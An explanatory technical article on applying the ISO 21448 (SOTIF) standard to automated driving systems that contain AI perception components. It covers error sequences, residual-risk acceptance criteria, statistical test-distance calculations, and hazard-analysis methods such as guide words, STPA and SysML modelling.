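# Model-based safety analysis of automated driving systems that mix conventional and AI-based components under the SOTIF standard

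## Driving automation, its AI components and the SOTIF standard

Driving automation uses sensors and software to do some or all of the driving of a road vehicle. Engineers grade it on a scale from SAE International, an engineering society. At Level 1, the system shares control of speed and steering with the driver. At Level 2, it controls both, but a human driver still watches the road. At Level 3, the system monitors the road and a person stays ready to take over. A Level 4 car doesn't need a person ready to take over as long as it stays inside its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. A Level 5 car has no such limit.

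Cars with driving automation can behave dangerously even when nothing in them has broken. For example, a car can drive at a stopped vehicle because its object detector missed it in the camera image, even though the camera and computer work and the software runs as written. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote ISO 21448 to address such hazards. The standard covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification, or a performance limit, that can lead to hazardous behaviour without any fault. The standard applies to automation Levels 1 to 5 and to emergency systems such as automatic braking.

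### From a sensor frame to the brakes

As a car approaches another car that has stopped in its lane, a sensor on the moving car produces a frame many times a second. The frame is an image if the sensor is a camera, or a cloud of points if it is a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), Krzysztof Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo and Hiroshi Kuwajima of the car-parts maker DENSO model the path of such a frame to the brakes. MoSAFE is their method for analysing the safety of this kind of chain from sensor to brakes.

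The frame goes first to the object detector, a deep neural network that outputs the objects it finds and their positions. For the stopped car, the most important output is the estimated distance to it. If the car is within range but the detector does not report it, the error is a missed detection, or false negative. A false positive occurs when the detector reports an object where none exists.

The tracker then links detections from successive frames into a continuous track of each object. Trackers commonly use a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones. Detectors often miss an object for a frame or two, so the tracker also has a "keep alive" rule, which deletes a track only after a set number of consecutive frames without a detection.

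The planner then applies the driving policy, the rules that set what the vehicle should do in a situation. In this case, it uses the tracked distance and the car's own speed, measured by a wheel sensor, to calculate how hard the car must brake to stop at a chosen gap behind the other vehicle. A controller converts the result into commands, and the brakes act on them. The car keeps moving during these steps, and the process repeats with the next frame.

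Systems differ in how much of this chain is learned from data. Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked their analysis with the driving software WISE-ADS, which has one AI-based component in the chain, a neural network that detects objects in lidar scans. The rest is conventional: a Kalman-filter tracker, a rule-based behaviour planner, a trajectory planner that solves an optimisation problem, and two controllers built on standard formulas for speed and steering. The software has driven a 2015 Lincoln MKZ on a test track.

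### Why engineers can inspect code but not a neural network

The keep-alive rule deletes a track if none of the last N frames contained a detection, and otherwise keeps it. An engineer can state this rule as a requirement, check the program against it, and work out what the tracker will do for every possible sequence of detections. This kind of inspection is one of the methods that ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, prescribes for software.

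A neural network has neither a complete specification nor a readable program to check against one. Developers train a network because nobody can write down, in terms of pixel values, which images contain a stopped vehicle. The network's behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights. Developers can inspect all of them, but no weight or group of weights can be read as a rule about vehicles. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), which assesses the software requirements in ISO 26262, lists both problems as obstacles to safety assurance, under the names "lack of specification" and "non-interpretability".

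Czarnecki and Kuwajima call a full behavioural specification of such a component "typically infeasible". They instead treat the sensor and the detector together as a source of random errors, and estimate from test data how often those errors occur. This makes sense even if the network is deterministic, because although its faults are systematic, its input varies randomly with sensor noise and endless differences in how vehicles, scenery and weather look.

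### Malfunctions and insufficiencies

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed chip in the brake controller that keeps the command to brake from reaching the brakes. The standard is based on the assumption that the intended functionality is safe, and it gives engineers methods to avoid or control the hardware failures and design faults that make a car deviate from that functionality.

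ISO 21448 addresses hazards that arise without a fault. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. No component has failed, so replacing every part with an identical new one would not fix the problem. The system's perception is not accurate enough for that sign in that place.

Faults and functional insufficiencies are harder to separate than the examples suggest. A detector that misreads a certain sign every time looks very much like a design fault, and ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults. It has a separate standard for the practical reason that the remedies differ. The introduction to ISO 21448 explicitly assigns the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to that standard alone. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver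 who stops watching the road at Level 2. It excludes cyberattacks, and it also excludes airbags and stability control, for which well-trusted methods of testing already exist.

### Editions and the companion document for AI

ISO published the first version of the SOTIF standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), in January 2019 as a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full standard. ISO has since withdrawn that version. National standards bodies voted on a draft standard in early 2021. The draft, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), uses "performance limitation" where the final text uses "performance insufficiency".

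The first edition of the full standard followed in June 2022. It extended the scope to all levels of driving automation, reworked the definitions to clarify how hazards arise, and added a clause on the period after cars reach their users. Work on a second edition began on 14 October 2025, according to the project page of DIN, the German standards body. The new edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, entered the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. Its published scope statement is identical to the 2022 one, so it doesn't show what will change, and the 2022 edition remains the one to work from.

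ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), tailors and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the AI elements of a vehicle. It adds a model of how errors arise in AI systems, a method for deriving safety requirements for those systems, and guidance on data, testing, safety analysis and monitoring in service. ISO has begun work on a successor. On 7 October 2026 it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, as a project in a new ISO 8800 series.

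### From insufficiency to harm

ISO 21448 is based on a chain of cause and effect, and the stopped vehicle can illustrate each link. The chain starts with a functional insufficiency, either in the behaviour specified for the whole vehicle or in one of its elements. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give examples of insufficient specification and insufficient performance in the detector. The specification is insufficient if the designers chose a detection range too short for the roads on which the car will drive. If the specified range is adequate but the detector finds too few of the obstacles within it, its performance is insufficient.

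An insufficiency can remain inactive for years until a triggering condition, a specific condition of the scenario, activates it. For a missed detection, this condition includes the vehicle that the detector misses and anything else that contributes to the miss, such as fog or an unusual appearance. ISO calls the resulting faulty output an "output insufficiency". In some designs, one such output is enough to make the car behave hazardously. In others, it does so only in combination with a faulty output from another element, as when a car has both a camera and a lidar and either could have detected the obstacle alone.

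The next link is hazardous behaviour of the vehicle as a whole, in this case the car not braking when it should. This behaviour creates a hazard, which the standard defines as a potential source of harm, here a potential collision. The same failure to brake would hurt no one on an empty road. If it happens when there is a stopped vehicle in the lane ahead, the standard calls this a hazardous event.

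Even then, harm may not follow, because a driver may brake in time or the vehicle in front may pull away. Harm is harder to avoid in a driverless car, which has no driver to step in, and at Level 2 if the driver has fallen asleep. ISO classes falling asleep as "indirect" misuse because it removes a chance to correct the hazardous behaviour but does not cause it. Switching on a highway system in a city, where it fails to react to a stop sign, is direct misuse, which can itself be a triggering condition.

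Under Clause 6 of the standard, engineers assess what harm a hazardous behaviour could do, regardless of its causes. They also set acceptance criteria, the limits that separate reasonable from unreasonable risk. Under Clause 7, they examine the insufficiencies and triggering conditions that lead to the behaviour.

### One missed frame, or seventy

Czarnecki and Kuwajima put numbers on the stopped vehicle. The car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), its top speed in the example, and the other vehicle stands 117.5 metres ahead. The car should come to rest 5 metres short of it, which leaves 112.5 metres for braking. To stop from speed *v* within a distance *s*, a car must brake at a constant rate of

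*a* = *v*² / (2*s*)

and 15² / (2 × 112.5) comes to exactly 1 metre per second squared, a comfortable level. The stop takes 15 seconds, or 150 time steps of a tenth of a second. The hardest braking the car can manage is 8 metres per second squared.

The following cases of missed detections assume one frame per time step and, for now, leave out the tracker and all reaction delays. If the detector misses the vehicle in the first frame only, the car travels 1.5 metres without braking. It then has 111 metres left to stop and must brake at 1.01 metres per second squared instead of 1, a difference no passenger would notice. If the detector misses the vehicle in the first fifty frames, the car travels 75 metres before it starts to brake, and the required rate rises to 3 metres per second squared, which is firm but well within the car's ability. After seventy missed frames, the stopped vehicle is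 12.5 metres away. Even to stop just short of touching it, the car would have to brake at 9 metres per second squared, which is more than it can manage. If the detector never finds the vehicle, the car hits it at full speed after 7.8 seconds.

A much shorter gap in detection can also end in a crash if it comes late in the approach, because little room remains and the policy lets the car speed up again whenever the road ahead appears clear. The tracker reduces this risk by keeping short gaps from reaching the planner. In WISE-ADS it bridges up to nine missed frames, so a single missed frame in the middle of an established track does not affect braking.

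Each of the seventy misses is, on its own, the same error as the harmless one, and ISO 21448 has no term for the difference between one miss and seventy. It defines an output insufficiency as a wrong output and does not address how many wrong outputs there are, how long they last or how they are spaced. The closest it comes is a note about the scenario, which mentions that several triggering conditions may build up gradually, and a road-sign example about the whole vehicle, in which the car brakes "at X g for Y seconds". Neither helps an engineer decide which runs of missed detections are unacceptable. ISO 26262 does not fill the gap, since it also treats errors one at a time, defining an error as a discrepancy between a value and the correct value.

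Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore add two concepts: an error sequence, which is the errors that one component makes over successive time steps, and a hazardous error pattern, which specifies the set of sequences that cause or may cause hazardous behaviour. A requirement that limits only the detector's error rate shows why these are needed. Suppose the detector must find the vehicle in 99 per cent of frames. Over a hundred approaches of 150 frames each, that permits 150 misses. If the misses are spread evenly, each approach has one or two, and nothing happens. But the detector would also meet the requirement if it missed the first seventy frames in each of two approaches, and both of those would end in a crash.

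## How the standard defines and limits residual risk

Engineers can reduce how often a detector misses stopped vehicles, but they can't eliminate the misses. Before selling the car, the manufacturer has to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough. ISO 21448 sets out how to make and defend that decision.

ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Harm means injury to people, so vehicle damage alone doesn't count. Residual risk, a term from ISO 26262, is the risk that remains after the manufacturer has implemented its safety measures. ISO judges whether this remaining risk is unreasonable by "valid societal moral concepts", which engineers cannot measure.

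The acceptance criterion expresses this moral judgement as a limit. The limit can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre, which engineers derive from traffic statistics, or it can be a comparison. For example, ISO suggests comparing an unwanted nudge from a lane-keeping system with a gust of side wind, which drivers already know how to correct.

Engineers cannot observe an accident rate over years of use before the car is on sale, so they also set a validation target, a test result that lets them argue that the car meets the criterion. ISO gives the example of an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. For the stopped vehicle, a manufacturer might set a criterion of one injury crash per 100 million km and a target of a test drive of a certain length without such a crash. A single criterion may need several targets.

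Putze, Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center found in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines hazardous behaviour, although ISO uses the term to define hazards, triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies. They propose defining it as behaviour that can lead to a hazard, and defining a hazard by harm alone. This removes the circularity between the two terms, but still sets no limit on how long a car may fail to brake.

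### The four scenario areas

The SOTIF standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether engineers know of them and whether the car would behave hazardously in them. A scenario involving a stopped vehicle can fall into any of the four.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a stopped car in daylight, which the detector finds reliably | Area 2: a stopped car in thick fog, which engineers have seen the detector miss |
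| **Unknown** | Area 4: a stopped vehicle of a kind nobody has considered, which the detector would find | Area 3: a stopped vehicle of a kind nobody has considered, which the detector would miss |

Most of the work under the standard goes into shrinking Areas 2 and 3. Under Clause 7, engineers search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, which turns unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones. Under Clause 8, they change the system so that known scenarios are no longer hazardous, for example by adding a sensor, handing control back to the driver, or barring the system from driving in fog. They then repeat the analysis on the new design.

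Clause 7 ends with a decision on whether the design can be safe enough. To pass, the design's residual risk must be below the acceptance criteria, and no known scenario may pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users. A car that crashes less often than human drivers on average, but regularly fails to detect stopped motorcycles, would fail the second condition.

Engineers choose test methods and validation targets under Clause 9. Under Clause 10, they test the sensors, planning algorithms, actuators and complete vehicle in known scenarios, and evaluate the residual risk from the hazardous ones. Under Clause 11, they separately evaluate the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios. Clause 12 brings the results together in an argument for or against release, and Clause 13 covers monitoring after release.

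The standard evaluates known and unknown scenarios separately because they need different evidence. Engineers can stage a known scenario as often as they like to measure how often the car fails. If the car meets a stopped lorry in fog once per million kilometres and fails to brake for it one time in a thousand, that scenario contributes one failure per billion kilometres. Unknown scenarios cannot be staged, so evidence on them has to come from driving widely enough to encounter them. A car can pass every test under Clause 10 without producing any of this evidence.

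Under Clause 6, engineers may drop a hazardous behaviour before this stage if each hazard it creates is either controllable in general or injures nobody. ISO 26262 uses finer grades of severity and controllability, and also grades exposure, meaning how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters. Putze and colleagues call ISO 21448's simpler scheme a regression and complain that ISO gives no reason for it. For this first screening, though, leaving out exposure makes ISO 21448 stricter, since engineers can't drop a hazard merely because it is rare.

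*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm (2026), analyses a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If its perception software misjudges the road, the system may engage where the driver still needs to steer. Under ISO 26262, this hazard received the rating "quality management", which brings no special safety requirements. Under ISO 21448, the same severity and controllability grades required the engineers to assess the residual risk.

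### Four reasons to accept a risk

ISO lists four rationales on which a manufacturer can base an acceptance criterion, and it permits others.

- **As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP):** the manufacturer reduces the risk until further measures would be out of proportion to the safety they add.
- **Minimal endogenous mortality (MEM):** the new technology must not add noticeably to the death rate of the age group that is least likely to die.
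- **Positive risk balance (PRB):** the system must prevent more harm than it causes.
- **At least as good as existing systems:** this rule is known by its French abbreviations, GAMAB and GAME.

Criteria for acceptable risk can give different answers about the same car. Suppose a new emergency-braking system would prevent 100 deaths a year in a large country and cause 10 by braking unnecessarily. Its risk balance is positive, and 10 deaths among tens of millions of people hardly change anyone's chance of dying. But if the system already on sale also prevents 100 deaths and causes only 5, the new system is worse than the existing one. If a cheap software filter would halve the 10 deaths, the risk is not as low as reasonably practicable.

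The choice of rationale also determines what data the engineers need, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk for assisted and automated driving* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Technical University of Darmstadt and the car-parts maker Continental. A positive risk balance requires an estimate of the harm the system prevents, ALARP requires a study of which further measures are feasible, and MEM requires mortality statistics from the market where the car will be sold.

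Putze and colleagues found that Clauses 6, 7 and 9 of ISO 21448 don't require manufacturers to quantify risk, whereas civil aviation sets a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This also affects vehicle approval in Germany, where the rules for automated vehicles accept compliance with ISO 21448 as proof of a state-of-the-art safety assessment. A manufacturer that does state its limit as a rate has to estimate the car's actual rate, which raises the question of how far to drive the car in testing.

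### How far a test fleet must drive

Take an accepted rate *A* of one harmful event per 100 million km, or 10⁻⁸ per km. A test fleet drives a distance *d*, and the car passes only if no harmful event occurs. Annex C of the standard models the events with a Poisson distribution, which applies when events are independent and their average rate is constant. If the car's true rate is *R*, then

*P*(no event) = e^(−*R* × *d*)

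A car that is worse than the limit might still pass by luck. The engineers choose the largest probability of this that they will tolerate and call it α. A car exactly at the limit passes with probability e^(−*A* × *d*), and every worse car has a lower chance. It is therefore enough to set e^(−*A* × *d*) equal to α, which gives

*d* = −ln(α) / *A*

At 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(0.05) is almost 3. The fleet must drive 300 million km without a harmful event. A hundred cars averaging 50 km/h day and night would need nearly seven years to drive that far.

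ISO sets no minimum confidence level. Its example uses 67 per cent, which would reduce the distance to 111 million km, while 99 per cent would raise it to 461 million km.

The 95 per cent means that a car at the limit would fail this test 19 times out of 20. It does not mean that a car that passed has a 95 per cent probability of being good enough. Cars safer than the limit often fail too. A car twice as safe as the limit has only a 22 per cent chance of driving 300 million km without an event, and a car ten times as safe has a 74 per cent chance. A car would have to be about 58 times as safe as the limit to have a 95 per cent chance of passing.

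Engineers can allow one crash in the test if they plan from the start to drive 474 million km. If they plan for 300 million km, see one crash and then extend the test to 474 million, the chance that a car at the limit passes rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extensions. After a failed test, the engineers must begin a new one, and they may have to modify the system first.

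### Splitting the rate by exposure, controllability and severity

Most hazardous behaviours injure nobody. Annex C uses this to shorten the test, by dividing the accepted rate of harm into factors:

*A* = *H* × *P*(exposure) × *P*(no control) × *P*(severity)

Here *H* is the accepted rate of the hazardous behaviour. *P*(exposure) is the probability that the behaviour occurs in a situation where it can cause harm, *P*(no control) is the probability that nobody then prevents the harm, and *P*(severity) is the probability that the result is as severe as the criterion specifies.

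Suppose a car sometimes brakes hard for no reason. In half of these cases another car is close behind, in 40 per cent of those the driver behind can't stop in time, and half of the resulting collisions injure someone. Then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, so one hazardous behaviour in ten leads to harm. The accepted rate *H* is therefore ten times the accepted rate of harm, or one hazardous behaviour per 10 million km. At that rate, 30 million km of driving are enough.

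The test is shorter because it counts hazardous behaviours, which happen ten times as often as harm. It is no less strict, since a single hazardous behaviour fails the car even if no other vehicle is near. But the result depends on the assumption that one in ten hazardous behaviours leads to harm, and the formula doesn't account for uncertainty in that figure. If three in ten lead to harm, a car that passes the test might injure someone every 33 million km, three times the accepted rate.

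In its example, ISO assumes that the factors are known from field data. Putze and colleagues object that the factors depend on the car. They give the example of a slab of ice falling from a lorry onto the automated car behind it. How often the car is behind a lorry depends on the routes it tends to take and the conditions in which it is allowed to operate, so a figure from one system may be wrong for another.

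The ice also shows that the same injury can have more than one cause. The car may follow too closely because its sensors can't judge the lorry's load, or it may swerve badly when the ice falls. ISO's equation has room for only one hazardous behaviour. If engineers test two behaviours separately and allow each of them the whole accepted rate, the car can cause twice the accepted harm. Putze and colleagues replace the equation with a sum:

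*P*(harm) ≤ Σ *P*(*T*) × *P*(*B* | *T*) × *P*(*E* | *B*, *T*) × *P*(harm | *E*, *B*, *T*)

The sum includes every combination of a triggering condition *T*, a hazardous behaviour *B* and a hazardous event *E* that can lead to the harm. Engineers need separate evidence for each factor for the particular car. The bound holds only if they have identified every such combination, so it does not cover the unknown hazardous scenarios of Area 3.

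### When the assumptions fail

The Poisson formula assumes that harmful events are independent. Suppose instead that they come in groups of ten, because low winter sun blinds a certain camera across the whole fleet at once. The average rate can still be exactly at the limit, but the groups are ten times rarer than single events. The car then has a 74 per cent chance of completing 300 million km without an event, although the test was meant to limit that chance to 5 per cent.

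The test routes must also resemble how customers will drive. If all harmful events happen in snow, and snow makes up 4 per cent of customers' driving but only 1 per cent of the test, the fleet will meet a quarter of the events it should. A car at the limit would then pass 47 per cent of the time. Engineers can safely leave out conditions in which the system is always switched off. They could also seek out difficult roads and correct for this statistically, but Betschinske and colleagues found nobody who had done so for road tests.

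The software must also stay the same. If developers retrain the detector after 200 million km, the new network may make different errors, and the distance already driven is evidence about the old one. Manufacturers commonly replay recorded sensor data through the new software to avoid repeating the drive. This doesn't work if the sensors change, because a camera with a different resolution or position would have recorded different data.

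### Emergency braking and the search for shorter tests

ISO demonstrates the method on an automatic emergency-braking system. The hazardous behaviour is unintended braking after a false positive. Another car may then hit the braking car from behind, or the braking car's occupants may fall.

The example sets the limit at the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Engineers divide the distance that all vehicles in a country cover in a year by the number of such collisions. They use a high estimate of the distance and a low estimate of the collisions to be cautious. They may add a safety factor, and they discount collisions in which the driver in front had good reason to brake. With invented figures of 600 billion km and 100,000 collisions, the limit is one unintended braking per 6 million km. The test distance is then 6.7 million km at ISO's 67 per cent confidence, or 18 million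 km at 95 per cent.

ISO doesn't state which rationale justifies this limit. Betschinske and colleagues interpret it as a positive risk balance, since a system meant to prevent rear-end collisions shouldn't cause more than it could prevent. On that reading, the limit is too strict in treating every unintended braking as a collision, and too lenient in assuming that the system prevents every rear-end collision, which no such system does.

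Even 18 million km of driving is expensive, and Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce the test distance, including the split by exposure, controllability and severity. They rated each on whether its effect is measurable, what could invalidate it, what is still missing before engineers can use it, and how much knowledge of the system's internals it requires. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. Every approach had gaps or other substantial drawbacks, and they found none that can fully replace field testing.

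One approach is sequential testing, in which engineers evaluate the data as they arrive and may continue testing after an event. This helps when events occur. If none occur, a sequential test at 99 per cent confidence can finish sooner than the ordinary test only if engineers accept at least a 92 per cent chance of rejecting a car that is good enough.

Bayesian statistics can further reduce the distance a fleet must drive without an event, but the reduction comes entirely from the probability distribution that engineers assume for the car's event rate at the start. They update this distribution as the fleet drives. A common starting choice, Jeffreys' prior, favours low rates and lowers the requirement from the ordinary test's 300 million km to 192 million. With a flat starting distribution, the requirement is again 300 million km.

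Extreme value analysis looks more promising. It uses near misses, which are much more common than collisions, to estimate how often collisions would occur. Åsljung and colleagues, whose work Betschinske and colleagues review, obtained collision rates consistent with traffic statistics from far less driving than the ordinary test requires. The estimates varied considerably depending on how the nearness of a miss was measured, and there is no agreed way to choose a measure. Simulated scenarios have a different problem because there is no accepted way to convert them into kilometres on the road.

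### What changes at Levels 3 and 4

At Level 3 and above, where no driver has to watch the road, the harm to be ruled out includes deaths, which human drivers cause very rarely per kilometre driven. The Poisson formula therefore gives test distances longer than any manufacturer can drive before release.

In April 2025, ISO published a separate technical specification for Levels 3 and 4, ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*. It includes requirements for defining risk acceptance criteria, for validation, and for operation after release. It gives calculating collision rates as an example of validation. It also describes a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe for a given function in a given environment. In December 2025, ISO marked the specification for revision.

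A 2024 draft, as quoted by Betschinske and colleagues, was more specific about road tests. It suggested that a Level 3 system needs about as much real-world test driving as a current Level 2 system. Manufacturers can afford that much driving, but it can't establish a much stricter limit on the event rate. Twenty million kilometres without an event would support, at 95 per cent confidence, a limit of only one event per 6.7 million km. A manufacturer that drives this far and claims a rate of one per 100 million km needs evidence from other sources too.

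### Scenarios that nobody can count

In the separate evaluation under Clause 11, engineers can put an upper bound on the risk from unknown scenarios by counting harmful events in road tests, even though they can't count the scenarios themselves. A test fleet on representative roads meets unknown scenarios about as often as customers will, so if it drives 300 million km without harm, that bounds the combined risk from all of them.

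The objection has more force when the fleet does find something. Imagine a thousand hazardous scenarios, each of which causes harm once per 100 billion km. Together they cause one harmful event per 100 million km, exactly the accepted rate. In 300 million km the fleet will encounter about three of them. If engineers fix those three, 99.7 per cent of the risk remains. If the risk comes mostly from a few common scenarios, fixing what the fleet finds will remove most of it, but nobody knows in advance how a new car's risk is distributed.

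Betschinske and colleagues describe a method by Hauer and colleagues for estimating how likely it is that a type of scenario with a given frequency hasn't yet appeared in the driving data. The method can't guarantee complete coverage, because a fleet that never drives in the mountains won't encounter mountain scenarios however long it drives.

Before release, the standard recommends exploring real traffic for new scenarios and testing fleets over long periods (Clause 11). After release, it requires a process for monitoring cars in use and resolving the problems that come up (Clause 13), partly to check whether the estimate of residual risk at release was accurate.

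Customers accumulate distance far faster than test drivers. A hundred thousand cars that each cover 15,000 km a year reach 300 million km in about ten weeks, which gives the manufacturer evidence that was impractical to collect before release. If harmful events occur at the accepted rate, there will be about three in that time. If the true rate is ten times higher, there will be about thirty, unless the manufacturer notices sooner and restricts or repairs the system.

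## Finding hazardous behaviours and the conditions that make them dangerous

The formulas in Annex C of ISO 21448 start from a hazardous behaviour that engineers have already identified, such as unintended braking. Engineers look for these behaviours under Clause 6 of the standard and for their causes under Clause 7. The standard suggests methods for both but prescribes none. Most of these methods are qualitative and produce lists and diagrams that later calculations use.

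### Guide words

A guide-word analysis starts with a statement of what the car should do, such as "brake for a stopped vehicle ahead". Engineers combine the statement with words such as "no", "less" and "more", and ask whether each resulting deviation could hurt someone. The technique comes from hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which chemical engineers devised for process plants. Czarnecki and Kuwajima apply it to automatic speed control and obtain three deviations from the braking statement.

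| Guide word | Hazardous behaviour | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| No | Braking interruption: the car doesn't brake although it should | The car runs into the stopped vehicle |
| Less | Insufficient braking: the car brakes less than it needs to | The car runs into the stopped vehicle |
| More | Unintended hard braking: the car brakes more than it needs to | Another vehicle hits the car from behind |

Braking interruption and insufficient braking lead to the same collision but can have different causes. A detector that misses the stopped vehicle causes an interruption, while one that places it too far away causes insufficient braking. The risk of unintended hard braking limits what engineers can do about either. If they set the detector to report objects it is less certain of, it will miss fewer vehicles but also report more that don't exist, and the car will brake for them.

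The list changes with the intended behaviour. When the car follows a moving vehicle, for example, a braking interruption is dangerous only if that vehicle brakes, and "more" also gives unintended acceleration. Engineers therefore repeat the analysis for each intended behaviour, then extend it to all the speeds, gradients, curves and levels of road friction in the operational design domain. They also have to check the intended behaviour itself, because a driving policy that specifies too little braking is hazardous even if every component carries it out perfectly.

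### STPA, step by step

Guide words help engineers find out what the car might do wrong, but not why. ISO 21448 suggests looking for the causes with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method developed by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. STPA treats accidents as problems of control, which can arise even when every component works as designed.

Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss can involve anything people value, including money, but an analysis under ISO 21448 considers only injuries. STPA defines a hazard more narrowly than ISO does, as a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. For the stopped vehicle, the loss is an injury to someone in either car, and the hazard is that the moving car is too close to stop in time.

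In the second step, engineers draw a diagram of the control structure. Commands run from the planner through the controller to the brakes. Feedback returns from the wheel sensor and from the lidar, whose data passes through the detector and tracker. Engineers also write down each controller's process model, the information about the world that it bases its commands on. The planner's process model records either the distance to the vehicle ahead or that the lane is empty.

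In the third step, engineers go through the commands in the diagram and ask when each would be unsafe. STPA has its own guide words for these unsafe control actions:

- **Not provided:** the planner demands no braking although a stopped vehicle is ahead.
- **Provided wrongly:** the planner demands hard braking in an empty lane while another car is close behind.
- **Too early or too late:** the planner demands braking only when the car can no longer stop in time.
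- **Too long or too short:** the planner ends its demand while the car is still approaching the stopped vehicle.

In the fourth step, engineers write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could occur. For example, the planner may demand no braking because its process model shows the lane as empty. The lane appears empty because the tracker deleted a vehicle's track after low sun dazzled the lidar and the detector missed the vehicle for too many frames. In another scenario, the detector works well but the wheel sensor underestimates the car's speed, so the planner demands too little braking.

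Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, applied system-theoretic process analysis to a Level 4 car that comes too close to a pedestrian. The two hazardous behaviours they considered were failing to brake to a standstill and leaving the lane towards the pedestrian. From these they derived 14 unsafe control actions. They set aside two that involved errors by a remote human operator and wrote 103 loss scenarios for the other twelve. Only 55 of the scenarios could involve a triggering condition as ISO 21448 defines it. Most of the rest described failures of control units or communication networks, which ISO 26262 covers.

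They then added a fifth step, naming triggering conditions for the 55 scenarios and the functional insufficiency that connects each condition to a scenario. They used 18 conditions, some of which applied to more than 40 scenarios. That number depends on how finely the team divided the environment. ISO distinguishes rain, sleet, hail, falling snow and lying snow, among others, whereas the team used only rainfall, wet roads, dirty roads and a dirty vehicle.

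Graubohm and colleagues also point out that in the first step of STPA, engineers only write down the hazards they already know, although several publications mistakenly present STPA as a way to find hazards. If engineers overlook a hazardous behaviour at that point, they will probably never look for its causes, so a guide-word analysis of the whole vehicle has to come first. The team considers it an open question how to check that an STPA was thorough enough, or how to carry one out for a complete automated car.

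### Fitting STPA to the standard

STPA is older than ISO 21448 and uses different terms, so its results don't directly provide what the standard requires. *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* (Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues, 2025) matches STPA's terms to those of the standard. Its example is U-Shift, an automated people mover that stops at a bus stop in Braunschweig.

| SOTIF term | STPA term | At the bus stop |
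|---|---|---|
| Harm | Loss | A collision injures someone |
| Hazard | Hazard | The vehicle is too close to a pedestrian |
| Scenario condition | Context of the unsafe control action | A person is waiting at the stop |
| Hazardous behaviour | Unsafe control action of the whole vehicle | The vehicle leaves its lane and drives over the kerb |
| Triggering condition | Causal factor | Snow covers the kerb |
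| Functional insufficiency | Causal factor | The designers made no provision for covered kerbs |

The STPA example in an annex to the ISO standard treats "unsafe control action" and "hazardous behaviour" as the same thing. Graubohm and colleagues reject this, because a hazardous behaviour is a movement of the car that an outsider could observe, while an unsafe control action is usually a wrong command inside it. Ahlbrecht and colleagues accept the match only if the control action belongs to the vehicle as a whole, so they would count "the car does not brake" as hazardous behaviour but not "the planner does not command braking". The difference matters because a wrong command from the planner might never reach the brakes, for instance if a separate emergency system overrides it.

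The term "causal factor" is also too broad, because it covers triggering conditions, functional insufficiencies and ordinary hardware failures. An engineer could write "snow" as the cause of an accident and consider the analysis finished. Ahlbrecht and colleagues therefore require every loss scenario to name at least one triggering condition and at least one functional insufficiency. In this example, engineers can address the triggering condition by keeping the vehicle off snowy roads or testing it there, and the functional insufficiency by changing a design that relies on a visible kerb.

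The method also adds two steps before the STPA. The first is a behaviour specification, a graph that leads from operating conditions, such as a sign and a person standing near it, through inferred facts, such as "a passenger is waiting", to the manoeuvre the vehicle should perform. The second is a guide-word analysis of this graph. Engineers apply the guide words to the inferred facts as well as to the manoeuvre, which lets them find additional hazards. If the vehicle wrongly infers that a bus stop is in service, it will perform the stop correctly, but in a place where the traffic behind doesn't expect one. Similarly, a car that wrongly places a vehicle parked at the roadside in its own lane will brake correctly for an obstacle that isn't in its path.

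The bus stop example is a simplified demonstration, and Ahlbrecht and colleagues don't claim that the method scales. They concentrate on triggering conditions for the whole vehicle, although the ISO standard also emphasises conditions, such as radar reflections, that affect a single element. They also acknowledge that nobody can guarantee a complete behaviour specification for a vehicle on public roads.

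### Keeping the analysis connected with SysML

A spreadsheet of a hundred loss scenarios is hard to keep up to date while the design changes. Many engineers instead use the Systems Modeling Language (SysML), in which diagrams of requirements, behaviour and components share one model. For the stopped vehicle, one diagram might show the scenario, another the expected braking, and a third the detector, tracker, planner and brakes. Links connect the scenario to the braking it requires, and the braking to the components that produce it.

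Suppose engineers realise that in fog the car may detect a stopped vehicle too late. They add a foggy scenario to the model and a safe response, such as driving slowly enough to stop within sensor range. They then follow the links in the model to every component that has to change.

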